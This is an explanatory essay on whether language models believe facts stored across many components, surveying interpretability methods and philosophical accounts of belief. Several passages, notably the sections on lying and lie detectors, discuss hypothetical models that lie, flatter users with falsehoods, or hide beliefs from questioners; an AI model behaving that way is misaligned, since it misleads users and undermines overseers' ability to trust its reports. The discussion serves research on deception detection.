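# What it means for a language model to believe something when its knowledge is distributed

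## The question, and how a language model stores and produces a fact

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the country of", a competent model ranks "Italy" first. People often say that such a model knows, or believes, that the Colosseum is in Italy. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is more than a figure of speech, and the question is hard partly because of how the model produces its answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined models on prompts of this form and found several mechanisms that each favour several answers. Most of these mechanisms can't arrive at "Italy" alone. The model ranks "Italy" first because their contributions overlap there, so no single component is an obvious candidate for being the belief.

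According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Someone who last considered the Colosseum at school still has a standing belief that it is in Italy, even when not thinking about it, and the belief becomes occurrent when it is active in the mind. Philosophers disagree about what a language model would need in order to have either kind of belief. Representationalists require an internal state that carries the content and plays the causal role of a belief. Dispositionalists require a pattern of dispositions to answer, act and reason. Interpretationists require that ascribing the belief be part of the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of the model's behaviour. The same model could therefore have a belief on one account and lack it on another.

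### Carrying information and believing

Many things, such as encyclopedias, contain the fact about the Colosseum without believing anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) accepts that a language model "contains" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but adds that saying "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech.

Many ordinary things carry information in this sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the standard examples: smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if, given suitable background conditions, P(*p* | *s*) = 1. A weaker version requires only that the state raise the probability of *p*, so that P(*p* | *s*) > P(*p*). Under both definitions, smoke can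 carry information without using it.

Belief differs from information in at least two ways. First, a belief can be false, whereas on Dretske's definition nothing can carry the information that *p* unless *p* is true. A theory of belief for language models must therefore allow for a model that believes the Colosseum is in Spain. Second, a belief must be usable. On the representationalist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a stored representation counts as a belief only if it is available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. The ink in an encyclopedia is a vehicle, meaning a physical state that carries a content, but only the reader draws inferences from it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes "use" among its four requirements for a belief-like state, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity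 across subjects.

Unlike ink on a page, a language model computes with the information it carries. The dispute is over whether it uses that information in the way belief requires. Shanahan originally argued against belief on the grounds that the bare model only predicts sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" probably comes after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system was for with how it works. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. The reply seems right, but it only removes an argument against belief, and someone still has to show that models track the truth and use it.

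Shanahan (2024) explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the earlier paper was about when the word "belief" is apt, and was not meant to settle the metaphysics. The word fits a bare next-token predictor badly. It fits a chatbot somewhat better, though a simple chatbot still cannot check whether that pot is full of water. It fits better still when the system can take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot. Assistants that do the first three are now common, so the encyclopedia comparison suits the bare model much better than it suits the products people use.

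A correct completion is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears. If a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes a reworded version with Hamburg, it would be odd to say it knows the capital based on the first answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares research on language models with the standard definitions of knowledge in epistemology, and finds inconsistencies and gaps in how language model researchers use the word.

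### From the prompt to "Italy"

The models discussed here are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares each meaningful direction in the vector's space to a slider that the layers move, whose setting records how strongly some property is present.

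Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. Attention heads carry information between positions, so a head at the final word "of" can retrieve what earlier layers have assembled at "Colosseum". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feedforward blocks, work on one position at a time. In Beckmann's idealised example, an attention head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP layer combines the two into a feature for the person, and that feature triggers associations such as playing basketball. Another head then carries the result to the position where the model uses it.

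At the end, the model compares the final vector with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that, because components only ever add to the stream, the score splits into one contribution from each. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

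logit(*w*) = *e*·*u* + *c*₁·*u* + *c*₂·*u* + … + *c*ₙ·*u*

where *u* is the fixed vector for token *w*, *e* is the starting vector at the last position, and each *c* is what one attention head or MLP layer added there. A function called softmax then converts logits to probabilities:

probability(*w*) = exp(logit(*w*)) / (sum of exp(logit(*v*)) over all tokens *v*)

A small example with invented numbers shows why addition matters. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and only two components contribute, one responding to "Colosseum" and the other to "country".

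| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from the "Colosseum" component | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit from the "country" component | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total logit | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 79% | 11% | 11% |

The "Colosseum" component alone would leave Italy and Rome tied at 47% each, and the "country" component alone would leave Italy tied with Spain. Adding the two components breaks both ties and gives Italy a fairly high probability.

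Nearly all the evidence involves the distinction between weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are numbers the model computes from the weights and the current prompt. While a model is working on a soup recipe, presumably none of its activations concern the Colosseum, and whatever information it has about the Colosseum is in the weights. Beckmann suggests that occurrent beliefs correspond to features in the activations, and standing beliefs to associations in the weights. Beckmann leaves the details to future work, and the mapping helps only if the associations count as beliefs. Most attempts to identify a model's beliefs examine its activations, so under this mapping they provide direct evidence about occurrent beliefs but only indirect evidence about standing ones.

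Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the actual next token would have scored a little higher. In later training, or fine-tuning, people or other AI systems often rate the model's answers, and the procedure shifts the weights towards producing answers that rate well. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that neither phase directly rewards representing the world, since pretraining rewards plausible continuations and fine-tuning rewards answers that please the raters. An answer could therefore reflect what raters liked, and we can't tell whether it does from the answer alone.

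Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token the model writes becomes input for later predictions, so the reasoning is part of the computation as well as a record of it. Researchers who doubt an answer can also examine the written reasoning, although it may not fully describe what produced the answer.

### Probes and interventions

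A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to detect some property from the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the activations alone. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, according to Goldstein and Levinstein.

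The model may keep track of the board, or its activations may record only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned enough Othello during its own training to work out the position from them. A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model uses it.

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing an activation partway through the computation and checking how this affects the output. If they switch a square from black to white inside the Othello model and its next move fits the altered board, the model was relying on that internal state. For factual prompts, a common method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activation of one component, and pastes it into a run on a different prompt. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, pasting in the output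 of one MLP layer flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

Belief is harder to test this way than grammar or board positions. Everyone can agree in advance that editing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a comparable test for belief, in which pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood leads the model to recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain. But the effect a belief should have depends on what else drives the model's behavior. An honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

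### What "distributed" can mean

The opposite of a distributed representation is a local one. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local scheme as one that uses one computing element for each entity, so that the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge. A model with a single neuron for the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy would store that fact locally. Representations can be distributed in several ways, which raise different problems for belief.

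In one sense of "distributed", a single fact is spread over many parts. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, calls such a representation "extended" and connects it with resistance to damage, since losing one unit does not lose the item. This kind of spread poses little problem for belief, since a printed sentence is also spread over many letters and still has a single content.

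Knowledge can also be distributed in the sense that a single part serves many facts. Course slides from the University of Toronto include both this sharing and spread in their definition, with each concept using many neurons and each neuron taking part in many concepts. The two usually go together, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that sharing can occur without spread, as when one neuron represents several features and nothing else represents any of them. Sharing becomes unavoidable in superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of *n* dimensions representing many more than *n* features. Sharing is the kind of distribution that threatens the idea of separate beliefs, because a change meant for a fact about the Colosseum may disturb other facts that depend on the same numbers. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that when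 a system stores knowledge as statistical association between strings, nobody can isolate its beliefs or update them one at a time. It also lists evidence that would refute its wider claim about the limits of language models, such as a pure language model whose degrees of confidence stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation.

Finally, a model can reach the same answer by several routes at once, as it does with the Colosseum. It is then unclear which route, if any, is the belief, or whether only all the routes together could be. Having several routes also makes experiments harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues report that later components sometimes compensate when a researcher disturbs an earlier one, so a part may have contributed to an answer even if the model still gives that answer without it.

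### Why the answer matters

Calling a statement a lie assumes that the speaker has a belief about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. It considers a model that developers have trained to claim the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes the sky is not green. But it might have come to believe the claim sincerely, or have learned the response as a conditioned reflex with no sense of asserting anything false. The output is the same in all three cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also relies on a notion of belief, since it proposes to detect only falsehoods the model knows to be false, and it raises the question of whether role-play should count. Without some account of belief, we cannot tell whether a lie detector has succeeded.

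Such detectors could be used in safety arguments. Cooney and colleagues give the example of an argument that needs at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Smolin and Wilder (2026) suggest in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that beliefs could also help users understand a model's decisions, and that developers might train on beliefs instead of supervising outputs alone.

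Researchers who try to elicit a model's latent knowledge, which is what it knows about matters they cannot check, make a similar assumption that there is something to elicit. If a model only tends to give different answers to different prompts, and has nothing that counts as its own view, then a better method of questioning would produce another answer rather than uncover a hidden view.

Eight kinds of evidence bear on this question. Philosophers argue about what would count as a belief and whether distributed storage rules it out. Circuit studies trace which components push the output towards "Italy" and how strongly. In editing and training studies, researchers try to change one fact and check what else changes. Probing studies look for patterns in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. Behavioural studies test whether a model's answers and choices are consistent.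 Smolin and Wilder, for instance, test whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts them. Role-play studies examine who the believer would be, given that the same weights can produce many characters. Researchers testing lie detectors have trouble proving that a model disbelieves its own statement. Work on eliciting latent knowledge, including *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), examines whether people can get a model to report what it knows when they can't check the report.

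## Three philosophical accounts of belief

An experiment can show that a model spreads a fact over many components, but whether the model thereby believes the fact depends on what a belief is. Philosophers had developed three main accounts of belief in humans and animals before language models existed. Representationalists look for a suitable state inside the believer, while dispositionalists and interpretationists look at what the believer does or would do. Many philosophers also call themselves functionalists, who think a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that functionalism is compatible with each of the three accounts, so it isn't a fourth account.

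### Representationalism

The best-known version of representationalism comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an internal "language of thought". On this view, to believe that water is H2O is to store a sentence with that meaning in a form that the person can use for reasoning and planning. Philosophers say metaphorically that such a sentence is in the "belief box". A standing belief is a sentence that stays in the box, and it becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it.

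*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Fodor's three conditions for a theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The theory must posit states that can be true or false, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of commonsense psychology. For example, people who want to stay dry and believe an umbrella would help tend to take one. Without the third condition, the test would be very easy to pass, since a thermometer reading can be true or false and can switch on a heater.

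The main argument for stored sentences is that they would explain how people can recombine ideas. Anyone who can believe that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can also believe that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and people can form any number of new beliefs, such as that elephants despise bowling. Both abilities make sense if beliefs consist of reusable parts, as sentences consist of words.

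The parts need not be like words, however. A map can show a river north of a mountain or a mountain north of a river. If a cartographer moves the mountain, its distances from the coast and the oasis change at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to work out each consequence. Inconsistent beliefs are harder to explain in terms of maps, since one map can hardly put the mountain in two places. The comparison is useful for language models because a map has no separate mark for each fact it represents. A representationalist who accepts map-like beliefs can also accept that a model's belief about the Colosseum shares its underlying representation with many other beliefs.

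A stored representation also needs content. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both derive this content from the representation's function. Dretske's example is a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so the magnets steer the bacteria into deep water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. On Dretske's account, the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water because their function is to indicate that direction. If someone moved the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets would keep this function but steer them the wrong way. The theory therefore allows for misrepresentation, unlike Dretske's definition of information. The bacteria still don't have beliefs on his account, because beliefs also require many such systems that guide behaviour together and that the organism acquired partly through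 learning.

On Millikan's account, a state's function is whatever effect of that state explains why natural selection favoured it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a language model's states functions in the same way, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Training updates, unlike mutations, are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter to a theory of function. This seems right, but it leaves open whether training gives a model's states the function of being true or only that of predicting text.

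The standard difficulty for representationalism is that people believe far more than they could plausibly have stored. In Daniel Dennett's example, most people believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats before anyone mentioned it, but presumably nobody had a sentence about it in the belief box. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Representationalists usually reply that such beliefs are implicit, meaning that the person can quickly derive them from something stored. This makes the boundary between what a person implicitly believes and what they don't believe vague, since quickness comes in degrees.

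Dennett and Fodor both discuss a harder case, a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, but none of them is "get the queen out early" or quickly implies it. The tendency comes from the strategies working together. If a representationalist counts this tendency as a belief, representation no longer seems necessary for belief, and representationalism risks becoming dispositionalism.

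A language model's knowledge of the Colosseum might resemble the chess program's tendency. If each component only favours a range of answers, and the model outputs "Italy" because the ranges overlap there, then perhaps nothing in the model represents that the Colosseum is in Italy. Alternatively, the components may represent this jointly, as the letters of a sentence jointly express its meaning. The representationalist needs evidence that the joint state does what a belief does, beyond producing one word after one kind of prompt. Fodor's three conditions don't require a belief to have a single location, though some philosophers argue that distributed storage rules out such states altogether.

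### Dispositionalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces dispositionalism with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. He behaves normally in every respect, and nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and this is the intuition behind dispositionalism. On Ruth Barcan Marcus's version, someone believes a claim if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were true.

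Older versions of dispositionalism tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone, but a belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe umbrellas work and want to stay dry. Some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason never to say so. Most current dispositionalists therefore include other mental states in the definition and count private dispositions, such as the Muscovite's disposition to condemn the purges in inner speech.

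Eric Schwitzgebel defends the most developed version of the dispositional account in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair, and so on. These dispositions make up a stereotype of the believer, and they hold only when other things are equal. Someone who wants to put off a suitor, for example, might wear the dungarees because they are hideous.

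Schwitzgebel calls the view "superficialism" because, on this view, facts about belief depend only on the surface. The surface includes behaviour, conscious experience and dispositions to move from one mental state to another, but not brain states or low-level architecture. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Something in an extravert's brain produces the sociable behaviour, but being extraverted consists in the pattern of behaviour and feeling, whatever produces it.

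Schwitzgebel also argues that this is the concept of belief people need. Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different internal architecture, so we say Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and we would use that word as we use "belief" now. Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum call superficialism unscientific because they think a science of belief should describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel answers that such a science would describe humans or mammals, but the concept of belief should also apply to aliens and machines.

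If Schwitzgebel is right, a model can have beliefs even if its knowledge is distributed. It could produce "Italy" through one component or a thousand, and only the resulting pattern would matter. On a strict reading of his account, a passing thought (an "occurrent belief") manifests a belief but is not itself one, so a pattern in the activations during one prompt would at most be evidence of a belief.

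Dispositionalism treats a person who has only some of the dispositions that go with a belief as an in-between believer. People with Capgras delusion claim that an impostor has replaced a family member, but they may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing relative. Some philosophers say that they only partly believe the claim. A child who repeats "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what doctors do is another in-between case. Many language models may be in-between believers of many facts. If a model names the right capital when a question is worded one way and the wrong capital when it is worded another way, a dispositionalist can describe exactly which dispositions the model has without supposing that a definite belief underlies them.

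#### Conscious experience and "belief\*"

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves conscious experience out of the dispositional profile, from "wide" dispositionalism, which includes it. Schwitzgebel takes the wide view, on which a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer. He argues that people who ask what a friend believes also want to know what the friend thinks and feels. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Their example is persuasive if we ascribe beliefs only to predict behaviour, but less so if we also do it to understand the other's inner life.

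Schwitzgebel's practical proposal avoids the dispute. A system has a "belief\*", with an asterisk, if it has the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions, whether or not it is conscious. A language model has the belief\* that *p* if:

- it consistently outputs *p*, or something similar, when asked directly;
- it often outputs *p* when *p* is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies *p*, denies what plainly follows from *p*, or professes ignorance about it;
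- it commonly draws important consequences from *p* together with its other beliefs\*;
- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless it receives evidence against *p*.

Schwitzgebel thought the models of early 2025 met these conditions for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. Models have improved a lot since then, so this failure is weak evidence about current ones. The conditions are still useful because they make dispositionalism testable.

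These tests are hard to apply to a dishonest model, which might deny *p* whenever anyone asks, as the Muscovite would, and so fail the first condition. A dispositionalist can still say that the model believes *p* if the belief shows elsewhere, such as in its plans, its chain of thought, or what it says when it has no reason to hide anything. If the belief would not show under any circumstances, then on this account the model has no hidden belief for a lie detector to find.

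### Interpretationism

Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ascribe beliefs and desires together. Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language and can observe only how the speaker behaves in its surroundings. The interpreter cannot work out what the speaker's words mean without assuming something about what the speaker believes, or the reverse, and so must work out both together. Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes.

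Dennett's version begins with three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the "physical stance" when we use the laws of nature to predict the arc of a diver. We take the "design stance" when we assume that something works as it should, and so predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. We take the "intentional stance" when we ascribe beliefs and desires to something and predict that it will act rationally on them. If Heddy is boarding up her windows, making phone calls and buying provisions, ascribing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming shows what these actions have in common, which a description of her muscles would not. On Dennett's account, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that the intentional stance captures well.

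In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defended a moderate view of how real these beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares them to the equator, which lets people say true things about where countries are even though it is not a physical line on the ground. This account is attractive mainly because it explains how people can be so good at ascribing beliefs while knowing almost nothing about brains. It also makes distributed storage irrelevant, for much the same reason as dispositionalism does.

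An interpretationist must accept that there is sometimes no fact about what someone believes. Davidson and Dennett both held that incompatible interpretations can be equally good. Suppose a user seems to want to hear that the Colosseum is in Spain, and a model says that it is. We could interpret the model as believing this and wanting to be honest, or as believing that the Colosseum is in Italy and wanting to please the user. Further questions would usually favour one interpretation. If no possible behaviour favoured one over the other, the interpretationist would have to say that there is no fact about whether the model lied.

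#### Thermostats and lookup tables

The most common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes belief too easily. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer. DeVita argues on similar grounds in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems.

The usual reply relies on the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report. Under pure interpretationism, a system has beliefs whenever someone can suitably interpret it as having them. Supplemented interpretationism also requires the system to meet some background condition. Dennett's condition is that ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The thermostat doesn't meet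 this condition, because a description of its switch predicts everything it does. A sufficiently sophisticated chess computer does meet it, and Dennett accepted that such a computer would have beliefs.

However, Dennett's condition seems to imply that a language model could lose a belief without changing in any way. At present, we can predict a model's answers far more easily by assuming it believes the Colosseum is in Italy than by working from a list of its weights. If researchers found a simple description of the mechanism that predicted the answers equally well, the model would apparently no longer meet the condition. Dennett answered a similar worry about humans by arguing that observers who could predict everything from physics would still miss a real pattern if they ignored beliefs. The same answer would let the model keep its belief, but it also makes it harder to deny that a thermostat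 has beliefs.

Ned Block objected to behavioural accounts by imagining a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation only by looking up replies in a list. Its programmers have stored a sensible response to every possible conversation up to some length, so it talks like an intelligent person. If Blockhead has no beliefs, then behaviour alone is not enough for belief.

Some philosophers accept that Blockhead would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that on purely behavioural views and on interpretationism, even a being made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who does. Such a being is presumably physically impossible, and Blockhead's list would be far too long to build. Other philosophers add a condition that rules out lookup tables. This seems more plausible, but it means that internal structure matters, which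 is a substantial concession to representationalism.

Actual language models are not Blockheads. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Every game starts with one of four moves, and a version trained only on games with three of those openings played equally well after the fourth. In another experiment, a small model learning a form of arithmetic first memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. Much more training produced a general method and then removed the memorised answers. These results show that models can do more than look things up, although both involve small models with narrow tasks. They are also less relevant to the Colosseum's location than to arithmetic, because nobody can calculate where the Colosseum is. People memorise such facts too, and the memory counts as a belief because of what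 they can do with it.

### Whether a trained model's states aim at truth

Many philosophers also require beliefs to aim at truth, which means that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. Someone who is not the head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake if they believe they are, even if the belief helps their confidence in the kitchen, but not if they only imagine it. This requirement is compatible with all three accounts. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to argue that some language models have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world.

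A model that has only been pretrained seems to fail this test. Its states are supposed to help it predict text, and a false state that does so is working properly. Hofweber and colleagues extend the point to models that learn a detailed picture of the world. If a simpler but inaccurate picture predicted the text better, training would favour it. For example, if most of the training text repeated a misconception, a pretrained model that repeated it too would be working properly.

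Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's states are for. A camera can have a similar effect if the model's states respond to what the camera picks up. So can training text, if developers chose it because it is true and it doesn't merely happen to be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that none of these connections to truth is perfect, since raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera shows only how things look.

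Shanahan was less impressed by fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model completing a sentence about a controversial politician might produce praise or a crude insult. If raters prefer neutrality, the fine-tuned model will write "a well-known politician". Shanahan describes this model as still predicting likely words, but ones that raters would approve of. This is a fair description of training on opinions, but it fits less well when developers reward answers that a computer can check, as they do for many mathematics and programming problems.

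The argument against pretrained models may also rule out human beliefs, since Herrmann and Levinstein's point about natural selection applies here too. If human beliefs can aim at truth even though evolution selected only for reproduction, a model's states might also aim at truth, because representing physics is a good way to predict a physics textbook. Hofweber and colleagues reply that if a state is a means to prediction, prediction is the only standard it has to meet. They would then need to explain why human beliefs have to meet a standard other than reproduction. Until someone does, the origin of a model's states is a weak reason to deny that it has beliefs, though it is a good reason to expect some of those states to reflect what people write rather than what is true.

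Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of credence, or strength of belief. They take the probability that the model will answer "Is it the case that *p*?" with some form of "yes", and compare it with the probability of some form of "no":

credence(*p*) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model assigns 60% probability to the various ways of agreeing, 20% to the ways of disagreeing and 20% to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Leaving out evasions avoids mistaking caution for doubt. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, the formula measures only "revealed" belief and fails if the model can lie. A dispositionalist could use it as a rough first measure, but a representationalist would want to know what inside the model produces the number.

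### Scepticism about language models, and some replies

Shanahan's deeper objection was that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them on evidence from the world, which a bare language model cannot do. Grace Helton similarly argues that believers must be able to change their minds in response to strong contrary evidence, which a model's fixed weights seem to rule out. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from the prompt, so a correction early in a conversation affects later answers. They suggest that models might therefore have occurrent beliefs in their activations even if the fixed representations in their weights are not beliefs. That would be strange, because one would expect knowledge of the Colosseum to be a standing belief.

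Other sceptics say a system trained only on text cannot represent anything outside text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus listens in on messages between two islands and learns to imitate them. Bender and Koller argue that when one islander describes a new catapult, the octopus can't understand what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that text about cats is caused by cats, and that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages. They also cite evidence that text-only models learn how things in the world relate to each other. For example, given a few examples matching numerical colour codes to shades of red, GPT-3 could predict the codes for blues. The objection also does not apply to models that take in images as well as text.

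Some of the dispute concerns meaning more than belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Even if this is right, models might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who recites French sounds without understanding them still has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the opposite view, that models are like printing presses and their text gets its meaning from human authors. They find that this view accounts for much new text but does not easily explain cases where a model makes up a name for something new. One possible explanation of such cases is that the model has beliefs and intentions.

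Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. Small changes in wording can change what a model says, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal on the basis of one set of beliefs. They reply that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and its varying answers are evidence of lying. The difference matters for a lie detector, because conflicting answers from two conversations could both be sincere if the first reply is right, but at least one is probably a lie if the second is.

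Coding agents, which plan and carry out long programming tasks, make the strongest behavioural case for belief. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains a bug and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because users set the goals, many agents start each session without memories, and training may have produced a mix of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They conclude that models have internal representations, but that whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires is an open question. They expect representationalists to settle the matter sooner, since researchers can inspect every activation in a model. Looking for representations that could constitute beliefs is already a prominent strategy, according to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*.

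Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about "language agents", which combine a language model with a written memory. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, in which each character keeps a file of observations and goals in English. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and invited residents and asked what activities they would like. An interpretationist can hardly explain this without mentioning the party. The case is also easy for a representationalist, because the sentences in the file affect the character's behaviour, so English serves as its language of thought. But this covers only the beliefs written in the file. The character's knowledge of what Valentine's Day is comes from the language model's weights, so the original question about distributed knowledge still applies to it.

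In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes the systems people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes *p*, whether or not it really believes it. Quasi-belief resembles Schwitzgebel's belief\*, but it starts from interpretation rather than a list of dispositions. The term suits researchers who only want to predict what a model will do. It doesn't remove the disagreement, since a pure interpretationist thinks a quasi-belief simply is a belief, while a representationalist will still ask what is going on inside the system.

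The accounts therefore lead researchers to look for different things in a model with distributed knowledge. To decide whether the model believes that the Colosseum is in Italy, they would look for the following:

| Account | What the model needs | Evidence for belief | Evidence against belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An internal state, possibly spread over many components, that carries this content and plays a belief's role in reasoning and action | Changing the state changes the model's answers, inferences and plans to fit the new content | Unconnected associations produce the answers, or the state affects only one kind of prompt |
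| Dispositionalism | A stable pattern of answering, reasoning and acting as if the Colosseum is in Italy, however the model stores the fact; on Schwitzgebel's view, conscious experience as well | The model gives the same answer in many wordings, draws the consequences and acts on them | The answer changes with the wording, or the model misses obvious consequences; a mixed pattern makes it an in-between believer |
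| Interpretationism | Behaviour whose best rational interpretation includes this belief, along with suitable desires | Ascribing the belief predicts new behaviour better than a description of the mechanism does | A simple mechanical description predicts equally well, or no set of beliefs and desires makes sense of the behaviour; if rival interpretations tie, there is no fact of the matter |

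## The argument that distributed storage leaves no room for beliefs

The best-known argument that distributed storage rules out belief is older than language models. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, put it forward as an argument about human minds. Connectionists explain thinking with neural networks, which in 1990 were tiny compared with today's language models. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist, just as witches do not. Ramsey and colleagues argued that one kind of connectionism leads to eliminativism:

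1. People ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states, each with its own content, that cause other beliefs and behaviour.
2. Some neural networks store many propositions but contain no such states.
3. If human minds work like those networks, nothing in them is similar enough to a belief, as people ordinarily understand beliefs, to be one.
4. Therefore, if human minds work like those networks, there are no beliefs.

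Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human minds work this way. They pointed out that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd could reject the argument's conclusion and infer that minds are not such networks. That reply isn't available for language models, which certainly are neural networks. Someone who thinks a language model has beliefs must deny either that it stores facts in the way the argument describes or that beliefs have to be separate states.

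### What people ordinarily assume about beliefs

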